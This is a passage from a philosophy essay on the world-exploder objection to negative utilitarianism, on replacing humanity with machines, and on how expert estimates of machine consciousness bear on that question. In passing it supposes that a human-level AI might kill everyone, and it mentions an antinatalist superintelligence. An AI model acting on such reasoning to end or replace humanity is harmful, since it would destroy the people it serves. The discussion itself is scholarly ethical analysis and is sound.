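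Smart's second reason is that the principles would conflict, and that anyone who takes negative utilitarianism seriously would let it override the other two. This is true of someone with no other fundamental principle, but someone who holds all three as fundamental can give priority to the ban on tyranny.

### Who made the argument, and how Popper answered

Knutsson reports that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius published this argument in 1955, before Smart did, and directed it against his own theory, on which no amount of good can counterbalance certain evils.

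Some indexes wrongly credit Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* to his brother, J. J. C. Smart. The mistake is understandable, because J. J. C. Smart repeated the argument in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973) and later wrote an essay with the same title. The ruler in his version is a "tyrannical but benevolent world exploder" who prevents infinite future misery, so his version also includes the suffering of people not yet born. He allows that somebody might like the principle enough to accept this consequence.

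Acton and Watkins (1963) discussed negative utilitarianism at length in *Symposium*. According to J. J. C. Smart's 1989 essay *Negative Utilitarianism*, both rejected the theory that Smart's brother had drawn from Popper. But the Center for Reducing Suffering points out that Watkins described himself as "sort of negative utilitarian", so he presumably wanted to give suffering some priority without concluding that the world should be destroyed.

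In the same essay, J. J. C. Smart argues that charity should stop us from reading Popper as a negative utilitarian, because he set two other principles beside the first and so would have been a "singularly muddle headed" one. Ord reports that Popper accepted that the conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were the criterion of right action, but said he had only meant it as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering agrees that Popper wasn't a negative utilitarian, but thinks that calling the principles rules of thumb understates his view, because he called the fight against suffering a duty and described the three principles as the most important ones of humanitarian ethics.

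Popper had political reasons for his proposal. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* quotes his warning that the greatest happiness principle "can easily be made an excuse for a benevolent dictatorship". Smart's ruler is a benevolent dictator whose excuse is the reduction of suffering, so Popper's principle can be abused in the same way if it is used alone.

Both Smarts accept the principle for more modest purposes. People agree more readily about evils than about goods, so relieving misery is a sensible aim for cooperation. J. J. C. Smart says that Mill and Bentham might disagree about whether poetry is better than pushpin, a children's game, but would agree that a visit to the dentist is better than chronic toothache.

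### A paradise with one brief pain

Smart's weapon would at least end cancer and torture along with everything else. In a harder variant, the world is already a paradise, but it will contain some suffering if it continues, perhaps only mild and brief. Someone can kill everyone in it instantly and painlessly. Knutsson says that, according to strict negative utilitarianism, it would be right to do so.

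He attributes this case to the philosopher David Pearce, but Pearce's question in BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument* (2005) involves no killing. Pearce asks whether it would be better if life had never arisen, supposing the only unpleasant experience in its history were a pinprick. He considers this a more serious challenge than Smart's. He argues that nobody could plan the extinction of all sentient life without causing distress, so negative utilitarians needn't favour it in practice. But Smart's ruler already has his weapon and can keep it secret, and Pearce's question doesn't depend on anyone's plans.

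One answer is that a pinprick doesn't involve suffering, because it lacks the emotional distress of bereavement or bone cancer. Pearce finds this ad hoc. It requires a line between mere pain and real suffering, and he asks who should draw it and whether the fate of the world should depend on where it falls. These are fair questions for someone who claims that all unpleasant experience has absolute priority, but a person who never claimed this, such as a defender of the lexical threshold view, isn't making an exception when she ignores pinpricks.

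A second answer is that the example trivialises the subject. Pearce points out that about 800,000 people kill themselves each year and that tens of millions are severely depressed or in chronic pain. These facts are a good reason to care about suffering, but they don't show how we should judge a world without such horrors. A theory that applies to every possible world must have acceptable implications for that one too.

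The remaining option is to accept that even a pinprick is too much. Pearce defends this by saying that evolution shaped our moral intuitions to spread our genes, so even a strong intuition may be a poor guide. He adds that people who think no suffering could justify ending the world have mostly never felt the worst kinds. His second point is a good reason for caution about torture, but it doesn't support the claim about the pinprick, because nearly everyone has had one and knows how little it matters.

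Pearce also describes a counterpart for classical utilitarians. Suppose the world's pleasures and pains balance exactly, and then someone pricks her finger. The total is now slightly negative, so a godlike classical utilitarian should end the world. By the classical utilitarian's standard, continuing and ending this world are almost equally good, so it isn't surprising that a tiny difference can decide between them, whereas in the paradise a pinprick outweighs an enormous amount of bliss. Perhaps both cases disturb people because so small a pain could justify killing everybody.

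### The complaint about killing and the complaint about value

The objection combines two claims. The first is that the empty world isn't better than the world it replaces. The second is that killing everyone would be wrong even if the result were better.

Knutsson thinks killing is central to the objection. He notes that critics who use it talk about violence and destruction, in phrases that make the negative utilitarian look like a dangerous fanatic. He distinguishes this from the milder complaint that the theory gives too much weight to suffering.

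The milder complaint can be made about cases in which everyone survives. Ord's utopians go from blissful lives to lives of muzak and potatoes. In a case by Johan Gustafsson, which the Center for Reducing Suffering discusses, the same people live equally long in two possible outcomes.

- In the first, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick.
- In the second, one person has a century of torture, and everyone else has a century without pleasure or pain.

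With enough people, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, so a negative utilitarian who adds up suffering across people must choose the outcome with the torture. Gustafsson thinks the outcome with the pinpricks is better by almost any standard, including equality and the position of the worst-off person.

The Center answers that the case gets most of its force from the idea that many small pains can add up to something worse than torture. If everyone in the first outcome instead has a neutral century and a pinprick, classical utilitarians must choose the torture too. Views that give absolute priority to preventing extreme suffering avoid the torture in both versions. The Center is right about this, but Gustafsson has another case against such views. In one outcome, everyone enjoys a century of bliss, but one person also has the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe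 at the end. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. If there is a sharp line between severe and less severe pain, these views favour the second outcome. The Center answers this much as it answered Ord's series of pains from agony down to a pinprick.

One can also object to the killing while accepting the ranking. A person may believe that the world would be better with nobody in it and still regard Smart's ruler as the worst murderer in history, because she denies that we must always bring about the best outcome. If the ruler has no duty to use his weapon, and using it would reduce suffering, then either we don't always have to bring about the best outcome or less suffering isn't always better. Smart's example doesn't show which. Ord says that he is arguing only against the unequal treatment of happiness and suffering, and that he is sympathetic to the utilitarian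 part of the theory. It is natural for someone like him to reject the claim that less suffering is always better. Someone who already doubts that the best outcome justifies any means has less reason to reject it.

### How a negative utilitarian can answer

The boldest answer is to accept that the ruler should use the weapon. Knutsson suggests that the best defence of this answer is to call the killing a lesser evil. He argues that killing to prevent something worse seems less objectionable than most other killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to kill a member of the public.

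The injured animal is in pain that the vet can't relieve, and the gunman is a threat to others. In Smart's case, most of the ruler's victims are neither in agony nor threatening anyone, and they want to go on living. The ruler also saves nobody, because the people whose later suffering he prevents are either killed by him or never born.

A negative utilitarian might also try to make the conclusion less shocking by describing how bad things already are. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. Both rated caged hens very low, at −8 and −7. For chickens raised for meat, one gave 3 and the other −8, which shows how much these ratings depend on personal judgement. But even if both had given −10, this would mainly support the claim about value. The misery of hens is a reason to close the farms, but it doesn't make it permissible to kill the farmers.

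The feeling that the ruler acts wickedly may be unreliable. In an appendix to the version of his paper on his website, Knutsson describes Torbjörn Tännsjö's defense of a doctor who kills one patient to save five others. Tännsjö thinks we recoil partly because evolution made us reluctant to kill at close quarters by physical force. But people also condemn Smart's ruler, who kills from a distance without anyone feeling anything. Knutsson also considers whether we err because we can't imagine so many people or such extreme suffering, and he replies that we could tell the story with fewer people and ordinary levels of suffering.

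A less drastic answer is to add a prohibition on killing. The Center for Reducing Suffering says that philosophers have often combined a priority for suffering with other values that would forbid destroying the world. Häyry and Benatar protect existing people in different ways. Smart would say that the priority for suffering must override the prohibition. But this assumes that reducing suffering is the more fundamental principle, and someone who adds a prohibition will deny that.

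The main difficulty is how strict the prohibition should be. Many people who accept such a prohibition allow exceptions when enough is at stake, and might let a pilot shoot down a hijacked airliner that is about to crash into a full stadium. If preventing a great deal of suffering can justify an exception, preventing the suffering of all future generations probably would. A defender could reply that the pilot acts to save the people in the stadium, who want to live, and that the ruler has no such people to save. This limit is sensible, but it gives weight to something other than suffering.

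One can also treat negative utilitarianism as only a ranking of outcomes, with no claims about duties. Pearce comes close to this when he writes that a negative utilitarian may privately believe it would have been better if the world had never existed, without wanting to end it. The result is no longer utilitarianism in the usual sense, since Knutsson and Ord both define the theory as an account of which acts are right, but this matters only to people who want to keep the name.

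We can't tell how to act from the ranking alone, and adding a ban on killing may not be enough. Suppose the ruler has no weapon but learns that a burst of radiation will painlessly kill everyone tonight unless he switches on a shield. If he does nothing, he hasn't killed anybody, and the outcome is better on the strict ranking. Most people would say he must switch on the shield. A defender of the ranking can agree, but she then needs a duty to protect people who want to live as well as a duty not to kill them. With both duties, she can condemn the ruler for using the weapon in the first story or leaving the shield off in the second, and still rank the resulting world as better.

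Finally, a negative utilitarian can give suffering less than absolute priority. Suppose the earlier figures for human survival describe a world like the present, and the paradise has the same 900 units of happiness but only one unit of mild suffering. An empty world scores zero.

| Version | A world like the present | Paradise with one mild pain |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | −600: empty world better | −1: empty world better |
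| Lexical | Empty world better | Empty world better |
| Lexical threshold | Empty world better | +899: paradise better |
| Weighted, w = 2 | −300: empty world better | +898: paradise better |
| Weighted, w = 1.2 | +180: survival better | +898.8: paradise better |

The threshold and weighted versions give the answer most people want about the paradise. Pearce objects that such compromises are intellectually messy and no longer pure negative utilitarianism. But purity isn't a reason to believe a moral theory, and he admits that a weighted view sounds more plausible.

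These versions handle the case of Smart's original ruler less well. The threshold view still ranks the world he destroys below an empty one, and so does the weighted view if the weight is high enough. In that case, combining either view with a duty to produce the best outcome still implies that he should use the weapon. Weakening the priority of suffering therefore helps answer the objection about value, but doesn't reliably answer the one about killing.

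### If people die out by choice

Now suppose nobody has a weapon. Over six generations, people have fewer and fewer children, each couple for its own reasons. They know what will happen if this continues, and nobody puts pressure on those who want a large family. Machines that feel nothing gradually take over the farms, the power stations and the nursing homes, so the last people grow old in comfort. The last woman dies in her sleep at ninety-four, and the machines launch a space probe on schedule the next morning.

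The complaint about killing doesn't apply here, because nobody has killed anyone. Popper's other two principles don't apply either, since there is no tyrant and everyone has tolerated everyone else's choices. The argument about duty is also much weaker. A strict negative utilitarian might say that people ought to die out in this way, and we may think he is wrong, but nobody would call the childless couples murderers.

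Others have discussed extinction without murder. Knutsson observes that David Heyd, who endorses the argument against negative utilitarianism, mentions only collective suicide and choosing not to have children as ways for humanity to end, neither of which requires a world-exploder.

The complaint about value remains even if everyone chose freely, because people can freely choose a worse outcome. The machines' world has no suffering, but it also has no friendship or laughter, and someone who thinks these are worth some suffering will still regard it as worse than human survival.

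Smart's own explanation of the ruler's wickedness is less useful in the voluntary case. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, he appeals to the happiness in the lives that the ruler destroys, but here nobody's life ends early, and the missing happiness belongs to people who were never born. He considers such people only in a footnote, where he suggests that conscious experience may be so remarkable that it is wrong to deprive them of the chance to "drink the daylight", an expression he takes from South Sea Pidgin. But he finds the metaphysics of this feeling odd, presumably because it's hard to see who has been deprived.

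His brother, J. J. C. Smart, is more confident. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, he imagines Adam and Eve deciding whether to have a child. If they have one, an endless line of happy descendants will follow, and if they don't, the human race will end with them. He argues that ordinary parents needn't think thousands of years ahead, because other people's descendants will probably make up the numbers if they remain childless. Adam and Eve do need to think that far ahead, because nobody else can continue the human race. For a classical utilitarian, their staying childless could be an immense loss even though it harms nobody who exists.

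J. J. C. Smart doesn't claim he can prove that such a loss matters. He compares a universe of one million happy beings with a universe of two million equally happy beings. He can't help preferring the larger one, but he says he wouldn't know how to argue with somebody who felt differently. The same is true of the voluntary case. Nobody is murdered in it, so a person who sees nothing wrong with the machines' world is disagreeing about whether missing happiness is a loss.

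It also matters a great deal that the machines feel nothing. Knutsson translates a newspaper article in which Tännsjö, a classical utilitarian, argues that humans should step down if wiser and happier beings can take their place. Tännsjö imagines a starry sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". If the robots have no experiences, the sky looks the same but lacks the happiness that was his reason for wanting humans to step down. A strict negative utilitarian finds both skies equally good, provided the blissful robots never suffer.

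People probably react less uniformly to this case than to Smart's ruler. In experiments by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, about half the people asked about extinction through sterilisation didn't find it uniquely bad. They weren't judging a voluntary extinction with machine successors, so their answers only weakly suggest that opinion would be divided.

This considerably weakens the objection as an argument against the ranking. Smart could rely on almost everyone's certainty that the ruler acts wickedly, but a critic of the voluntary case has to rely on the judgement that the machines' world isn't better than a world like ours, which is the point in dispute. She can support that judgement by arguing that happiness can compensate for suffering, but the example gives her opponent little new reason to agree.

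The objection is stronger if we set the voluntary case in the paradise. Its inhabitants could expect endless generations of bliss, with a single pinprick. They stop having children anyway, and unfeeling machines replace them. Nobody is killed, and the paradise contains no horrors that might justify its loss. Strict and lexical negative utilitarians still have to say that the replacement is an improvement. Few people could believe that, so the case counts heavily against those two versions. It doesn't count against the threshold view, which ranks the paradise above the machines. That view ranks the machines higher only when the human future contains extreme suffering, as any future like the present would.

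## Do other moral theories escape the world-exploder objection?

Many philosophers who use the world-exploder objection against negative utilitarianism favour another theory on which the right act is the one with the best results. Knutsson argues in *The world destruction argument* that such theories can also recommend killing everyone, though in different circumstances. If he is right, the objection is no reason to prefer them to negative utilitarianism. He had already compared negative and classical utilitarianism on this point in *Thoughts on Ord's "Why I'm not a negative utilitarian"* (2016).

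### The replacement argument

Suppose someone painlessly kills everyone alive and replaces them with equally happy new people. Total happiness minus suffering stays the same, so a classical utilitarian seems to have no grounds to object. Jamieson (1984), in *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*, called this the Replacement Argument. In a passage that Knutsson quotes, Jamieson writes that the argument is supposed to show that "a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive", provided new people replace them. He adds that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly for this reason.

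The same problem arises if a farmer painlessly kills a contented pig and raises another that is just as contented, since total wellbeing is no lower than before. Pluhar (1990), in *Utilitarian killing, replacement, and rights*, credits utilitarianism with extending moral concern to all sentient beings, but notes that it appears to allow killing the innocent when this maximises utility. Philosophers have written a good deal about this problem in cases involving pigs, infants and transplant patients. Knutsson finds that they have barely mentioned the replacement of all humanity since 1984, although they still regularly cite Smart's argument about the ruler with the weapon.

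In Jamieson's version, the new people are only as happy as the old ones, so classical utilitarianism implies that the killing is permissible. If the new people are even slightly happier, and nothing else would produce a higher total, it implies that the killing is obligatory.

### Knutsson's five cases

Knutsson collects five cases from the literature. Two of them are objections to negative utilitarianism.

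- **Elimination.** Someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth. This is Smart's case.
- **Paradise with Suffering.** Someone can do the same in a paradise that would otherwise contain a little suffering.

The other three are objections to classical utilitarianism, which Knutsson calls "traditional".

- **Traditional Utilitarian Elimination.** If humans or other sentient beings survive, the future will contain more suffering than happiness. Someone can painlessly kill them all.
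- **Suboptimal Earth.** Someone can kill everyone and replace them with new sentient beings, such as genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. The total of happiness minus suffering would then be greater, possibly only slightly.
- **Suboptimal Paradise.** The world is a paradise without any suffering. Someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have more well-being in total, again possibly only slightly more.

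In each case, the criticized theory implies that the killing would be right. J. J. C. Smart thought that a classical utilitarian could become a world-exploder only by being a pessimist like Schopenhauer. Knutsson replies that nothing close to such pessimism is necessary. Even if people alive today are happy on the whole, total well-being in the future could be negative if enough miserable beings came after them. In Suboptimal Earth, the theory implies that the killing would be right even if the future would otherwise be good, because the alternative is better.

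### Which successors each theory favours

The earlier figures for human survival, 900 units of happiness and 600 of suffering, show how the two theories differ. Suppose sentient machines could replace us and have 2,000 units of happiness and 1,500 of suffering. They would be happier than people on balance but also suffer more in total. Non-conscious machines again score zero.

| Theory | Human survival | Non-conscious machines | Happier machines that also suffer |
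|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | +300 | 0: keep people | +500: replace people |
| Weighted, w = 1.2 | +180 | 0: keep people | +200: replace people |
| Weighted, w = 2 | −300 | 0: replace people | −1,000: keep people |
| Strict negative | −600 | 0: replace people | −1,500: keep people |

Classical and strict negative utilitarians give opposite verdicts on both kinds of machine. Knutsson uses a case like the one in the last column to show that negative utilitarianism sometimes forbids a massacre that classical utilitarianism requires.

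A strict negative utilitarian would accept sentient successors who suffered less in total than people would, but would always prefer successors who didn't suffer at all. If the successors felt only bliss, both theories would favour them over human survival.

### Philosophers who welcome happier successors

Some philosophers think it would be good if happier beings replaced humanity. In the newspaper article that Knutsson translates, Tännsjö thinks it is good that old people die and make room for others who can see the world with fresh eyes, and he extends this thought to the whole species. He imagines successors who are more peaceful and inventive than people and cope better with threats to their existence. He guesses that genetically improved beings would come first and artificial intelligences later, until blissful robots filled the sky.

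Knutsson knows of no passage in which Tännsjö recommends killing everyone to fill the sky with happy robots, and he suggests that Tännsjö may have a gradual, peaceful change in mind. But Tännsjö also defends the doctor who kills one patient to save five, so it is hard to see how he could consistently object to killing everyone if that were the only way to bring about such a future. He also appears to accept Smart's objection to negative utilitarianism, which makes him a good example of the philosophers Knutsson has in mind.

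*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller 2017) makes a more detailed case for replacement. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait, including consciousness and the capacity for joy. He also assumes that leaving out human failings such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and bodies that wear out will be fairly easy.

Shiller starts from a principle that most people accept, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves in ways that set future generations back far more than we gain, for example by heating the climate, even if our choice also affects who will be born. He argues that we should then also accept that we ought to make future generations much better off if this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. Because our choices affect who will exist, a rule against lowering future well-being has to forbid choosing a future with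 a lower level of well-being, rather than making particular people worse off. Shiller sees no clear difference between this rule and a duty to choose a future with a higher level.

He then applies this to land, energy and raw materials, which are limited. He concludes that once artificial beings could use these resources to live significantly better lives than humans, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them. He rules out forcing this on anyone and doesn't want anybody to commit suicide. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. The last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller claims only that replacement would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, not that it is a strict duty, and he allows that a right to reproductive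 autonomy may entitle people to have natural children anyway.

Some readers may object that human imperfections give life depth. Shiller replies that designers could give the machines whatever imperfections improve a life, and that we are unlikely to have ended up with the ideal amount of misery by luck. We might improve human beings instead, but he expects building good lives from scratch to be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair. On diversity, he thinks that artificial beings could differ from one another much more than people do, and that a few small human communities could remain.

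Someone with a suffering-focused view can accept the principle about harms and reject the one about benefits, because choosing a future full of misery makes its inhabitants suffer, while nobody suffers from our failure to create happier beings. Shiller objects that nearly every policy has some bad effects in the far future, so we could do very little if benefits never compensated for harms. This is a serious problem for someone who forbids all harm, but less serious for someone who chooses the policy with the least total suffering.

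Shiller's argument also requires the machines to be conscious. Non-conscious machines would have no well-being, so making room for them would benefit no future generation. He mentions three natural ways to resist his conclusion: doubting machine consciousness, saying that humans have some value that is hard to replace, or saying that we owe little to future generations. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), a commentary on an article by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, traces the idea of desirable artificial successors to Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994.

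### Three replies that both theories can use

Knutsson considers three ways utilitarians have defended themselves against smaller cases, such as the doctor who kills one patient for her organs. He asks whether any of them helps classical utilitarians more than negative utilitarians.

A classical utilitarian might argue that the killing her theory recommends is less objectionable than it seems. She might say that her theory recommends killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does, but Knutsson finds this unclear because nobody has explained how to count possible situations. She might also describe a glorious future, as Tännsjö does, but a negative utilitarian can respond by describing a terrible one. Knutsson cites a historian of torture who wrote that late twentieth-century methods cause far more intense pain than earlier ones, and he expects future methods to be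 even worse.

Knutsson thinks negative utilitarians are in a stronger position than classical utilitarians, because they can defend the killing as a lesser evil. A classical utilitarian can also call the massacre in Suboptimal Earth a lesser evil, but if the successors will suffer more than people would have, she can only mean that forgoing the successors' happiness would be worse than the killing. Knutsson doesn't believe that creating happier beings could justify anything as serious as killing.

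His comparison is less favourable to negative utilitarianism in the paradise cases. The ruler in Paradise with Suffering kills billions of happy people to prevent a pain that may be no worse than a pinprick. If adding happiness is too weak a reason for such a killing, preventing a pinprick must also be too weak a reason.

**The killing would almost never have the best results.** Utilitarians of both kinds have strong practical reasons to cooperate with people who have other values, because compromise makes them more likely to achieve their most important goals. Knutsson adds an argument from decision theory. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents who reason as we do, so a decision to kill for our own values is some evidence that others will kill for values we reject, which both kinds of utilitarian must count against the killing.

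Knutsson doubts the argument that negative utilitarians are the more realistic danger because killing everyone would be easier than killing everyone and also creating successors. He thinks a nuclear war probably wouldn't cause extinction, and that other methods of killing everyone would be extremely difficult. An artificial intelligence as capable as humans might manage it, but it could then spread through space and create vastly more sentient beings, which gives a negative utilitarian a reason not to use one. A classical utilitarian might welcome such expansion, but she also has reason to be careful, because a mistake could prevent an enormous amount of happiness or create suffering instead.

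Knutsson also discusses wild animals, the possible re-evolution of sentient life and the colonisation of space, and finds arguments on both sides. He judges the two theories roughly equally likely to recommend killing everyone in some real situation, though he doesn't claim to have settled the question.

**A good utilitarian would never be disposed to kill everyone.** Some utilitarians, such as R. M. Hare, distinguish what makes an act right from how people should make decisions. They think people tend to do more good by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating each time. Someone who has thoroughly learned not to kill will refuse to kill everyone, even if she has the chance.

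Knutsson answers that training people not to kill doesn't change which act is right. If killing everyone would have the best results, a person trained to refuse acts wrongly by refusing. The best dispositions may also differ from person to person, so it might be best for at least one president or dictator to be ready to kill when enough is at stake. And if utilitarians should ever calculate, they should presumably do so when the fate of the world depends on their choice. These difficulties apply to both traditional and negative utilitarianism.

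Knutsson concludes that arguments of this kind are at least as persuasive against classical utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism, so as things stand they are "not a reason to reject negative utilitarianism in favour of traditional utilitarianism". This doesn't imply that negative utilitarianism is true, since both theories might be false.

He expects much the same result for prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Adding other values doesn't automatically avoid the objection. A theory that also values beauty and requires people to be courageous may still imply that someone should destroy the world and create a happier and more beautiful one, provided she can do it without cowardice.

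### Is the comparison fair?

In *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought experiments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Richard Ngo asked whether utilitarians accept the conclusion about Suboptimal Earth. Carl Shulman, who sympathises with consequentialism but isn't a utilitarian, rejected it. He thinks utilitarians should commit to not trampling on people with other values, because everyone gains more from cooperation than from conflict. He also gives more weight to contractarian considerations about the terms on which people could agree to live together. He finds it absurd to refuse to leave even one solar system to the beings who already exist when billions of galaxies are available.

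Knutsson asked about a totalitarian leader powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Shulman answered that even this leader might be living in a computer simulation designed to test him, or might have to deal with aliens later. But he granted that one could stipulate such possibilities away, and that a purely utilitarian leader would then commit atrocities. He saw this as a reason to keep pure utilitarians from gaining that much power, and said it applies even more strongly to negative utilitarians, because they see no intrinsic good in any life, however much the being living it values it.

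Shulman is right that strict negative utilitarianism is further from what most people want, and this could matter a great deal for deciding whom to trust with power. But his argument supports Knutsson's claim about classical utilitarianism in one respect, because once practical considerations are set aside, Shulman can condemn the leader only by appealing to values that a pure classical utilitarian doesn't accept.

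A classical utilitarian usually has no reason to kill people if there is room for everyone. In the example above, keeping people (+300) and adding the happier machines (+500) would give a total of +800, which is better than the +500 from replacing people. A strict negative utilitarian would still have a reason to kill people, because they would go on suffering wherever they lived. This difference between the theories disappears only when room runs out. If the machines could get more happiness out of the Earth than people do, a classical utilitarian who cares only about the total would want them to have the Earth as well, however many other planets they had.

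*Against Animal Replaceability* offers utilitarians another way to resist the replacement argument. It argues that the value of a new animal's life can make up for a killing only if the new life is a consequence of that killing. A farmer who kills one pig and then breeds another performs two actions, and the second pig exists because of the breeding. In Elimination, by contrast, the killing itself prevents the suffering. If this is correct, a classical utilitarian can condemn some replacements, while a negative utilitarian still has to approve of Smart's ruler. But the argument wouldn't help if a single action both killed and created, as when someone switches on a machine that kills everyone and builds their successors from the same materials. It may also not help if the new beings couldn't exist unless the old ones made room for them, because the killing is then at least part of what brings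 them about.

Another objection is that the comparison addresses the complaint about killing but not the complaint about value. In the forum discussion, Wei Dai proposed a version in which nearly all humans become utilitarians and willingly give up their places to happier beings. One participant found this much less repugnant because nobody imposes anything on anyone.

If the inhabitants of a paradise voluntarily let even happier beings replace them, we might think them excessively generous, but we could understand why they considered the new world better. We couldn't understand this if they let unfeeling machines replace them. So Knutsson's argument succeeds against critics who rely on the horror of killing everyone, but not against those who object to judging the resulting world better.

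### Theories that forbid the killing

A theory can condemn the killing in all five cases if it forbids killing for a reason that doesn't depend on the total. In *War and Massacre* (1972), Thomas Nagel distinguishes utilitarianism, which gives priority to what will happen, from absolutism, which gives priority to what one is doing. On an absolutist view, people may not murder others even to bring about a better result, so the killing is wrong whether the victims' successors would be happier or would feel nothing.

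Rights against being killed can also rule out killing everyone, but only if they limit what each person may do. Suppose a theory instead treats rights violations as bad results and requires people to minimise them. If half a million people were murdered every year and humanity would otherwise survive for more than 16,000 years, painlessly killing eight billion people now would prevent more murders than it involved. Smart's ruler would then have a duty to use his weapon.

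Nagel admits that limits on action can be hard to accept when the stakes are high. Someone might believe that torturing a prisoner could prevent a disaster, or that bombing a village could end a campaign of terrorism, and still suspect that he must not do it. A believer in rights could face a similar dilemma if the future contained enough torture. She would feel much less pressure in Suboptimal Earth, where the only gain is the extra happiness of beings who don't exist yet and have no right to be created.

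Contractualists, by contrast, hold that an act such as killing is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) uses this view to consider four reasons why human extinction might be wrong.

1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. Rational life and civilization would be lost.
3. Existing people would suffer pain or death.
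4. There would be various psychological traumas.

She argues that contractualists can accept only the reasons that appeal to pain or death, or to trauma. On this view, Smart's ruler acts wrongly even though his weapon is painless, because his victims have a strong objection to dying. The people in Suboptimal Earth have the same objection, and the happier machines have no competing claim if they don't exist yet.

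These reasons may not apply if people die out by choice. If the last generation lives comfortably, dies naturally and isn't distressed about having no successors, nobody suffers a harm that would make the extinction wrong on Finneron-Burns's account. Unfeeling machines taking over afterwards wouldn't change this. A contractualist can agree with a negative utilitarian that such an ending wrongs nobody, but needn't agree that it is better than human survival, because contractualism is a theory about how to treat people and doesn't by itself rank worlds.

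A contractualist who finds this too permissive could argue that possible people have a claim to exist. The loss of future humans would then count against extinction. But Shiller's machines are possible beings too, and if they would have better lives than humans, they could complain at least as strongly about a humanity that left no room for them.

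## Would replacing people with machines reduce suffering in practice?

The earlier rankings assumed that the machines certainly feel nothing, and most of them compared only the end states. Someone who wanted to reduce suffering couldn't rely on either simplification, because the machines might be sentient, people would suffer while the machines took over, and animals might go on suffering afterwards.

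If we count all of this, replacement lowers expected suffering only if

T + p × M + A₁ < S + A₀

T is the suffering the transition causes, p is the chance that the machines suffer, and M is how much they would suffer if they do. S is the suffering human survival would bring. A₁ is how much the remaining animals suffer after a replacement, and A₀ is how much animals suffer if people survive.

Human survival contained 600 units of suffering in the earlier examples. Suppose the transition causes 40 units, animals suffer equally either way, and the machines would suffer 10,000 units if they could suffer at all. The animals cancel out, which leaves

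40 + 10,000p < 600, so p < 560 / 10,000 = 5.6 percent.

If the chance that the machines are sentient is 5 percent, replacement brings 540 expected units of suffering, which is less than human survival would bring. At 6 percent it brings 640, which is more. The highest chance at which replacement still reduces expected suffering depends heavily on M, the amount sentient machines would suffer. If M is 100,000 units, the chance must be below 0.56 percent. If M is only 500, replacement reduces suffering even if the machines are certain to suffer.

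The figure for human survival may be too low, because people who survive may build sentient machines themselves. A 3 percent chance that they cause the same 10,000 units of suffering adds 300 to S and raises the limit to 8.6 percent.

The figure for the transition may also be too low. Metzinger predicts that humanity would immediately declare war on the antinatalist superintelligence he imagines. If such a war added 560 units or more, replacement would not reduce expected suffering even if the machines certainly felt nothing. An attempt at replacement can also fail. If a failed attempt still causes 40 units and people then carry on as before, p must be below 5.2 percent for an attempt with an even chance of success to reduce expected suffering, and below 2 percent for one with a one in ten chance. If the chance of success is less than about 6.7 percent, the attempt increases expected suffering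 whatever the value of p.

A person who holds the lexical threshold view would do this calculation for extreme suffering first. Human survival contained 50 units of extreme suffering. If the transition adds 5 units and sentient machines would add 2,000, the limit is (50 − 5) / 2,000, or 2.25 percent.

### What experts believe about machine consciousness

Few experts think today's AI systems are conscious. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), about 3 percent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards this view in a 2020 survey, and 82 percent rejected it or leaned against it. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) describes a team of neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers who compared existing systems with six scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness, but thought future systems could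 have the features these theories link to it.

Estimates for the future are much higher. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports a survey that asked 582 AI researchers when AI systems with subjective experience would exist. The median probabilities were 1 percent for 2024, 25 percent by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) put similar questions to 67 specialists in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields in early 2025. The median estimates were 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take the subject seriously.

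*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports a survey of 247 people, recruited through two consciousness conferences in 2025, that asked which groups have some conscious members. Six percent selected current AI systems and 39 percent selected future ones. Respondents had no way to say that they didn't know, so some who left a box empty may have been unsure.

These figures concern whether any conscious machine will exist anywhere, including one that somebody builds to be conscious, so none of them is the p in the inequality. A civilization whose designers had tried hard to keep it unfeeling might be less likely to contain consciousness. But it would also contain an enormous variety of systems, and M would be large if even one common type suffered.

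Conscious machines wouldn't necessarily suffer. If the machines have a 50 percent chance of being conscious, the total chance that they suffer on the assumed scale stays below 5.6 percent only if that chance would be less than 11.2 percent for conscious machines. Caviola and Saad's participants disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad on balance, though they leaned slightly towards good. That would do little to reassure a strict negative utilitarian, who counts only the suffering.

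Calculated probabilities of consciousness depend heavily on the assumptions, as Hoel noted. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) assesses current language models at five levels of description, including outward behaviour and information processing. With equal confidence in all five levels, an optimist's reading of the evidence gives a probability of 39.7 percent, and a more sceptical reading gives 0.5 percent. In another test, keeping the optimist's reading and changing only the confidence in each level lowers the probability from 79.3 to 9.9 percent. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes its model as an early proof of concept and expresses doubt that scientists will agree on consciousness within the next several years.

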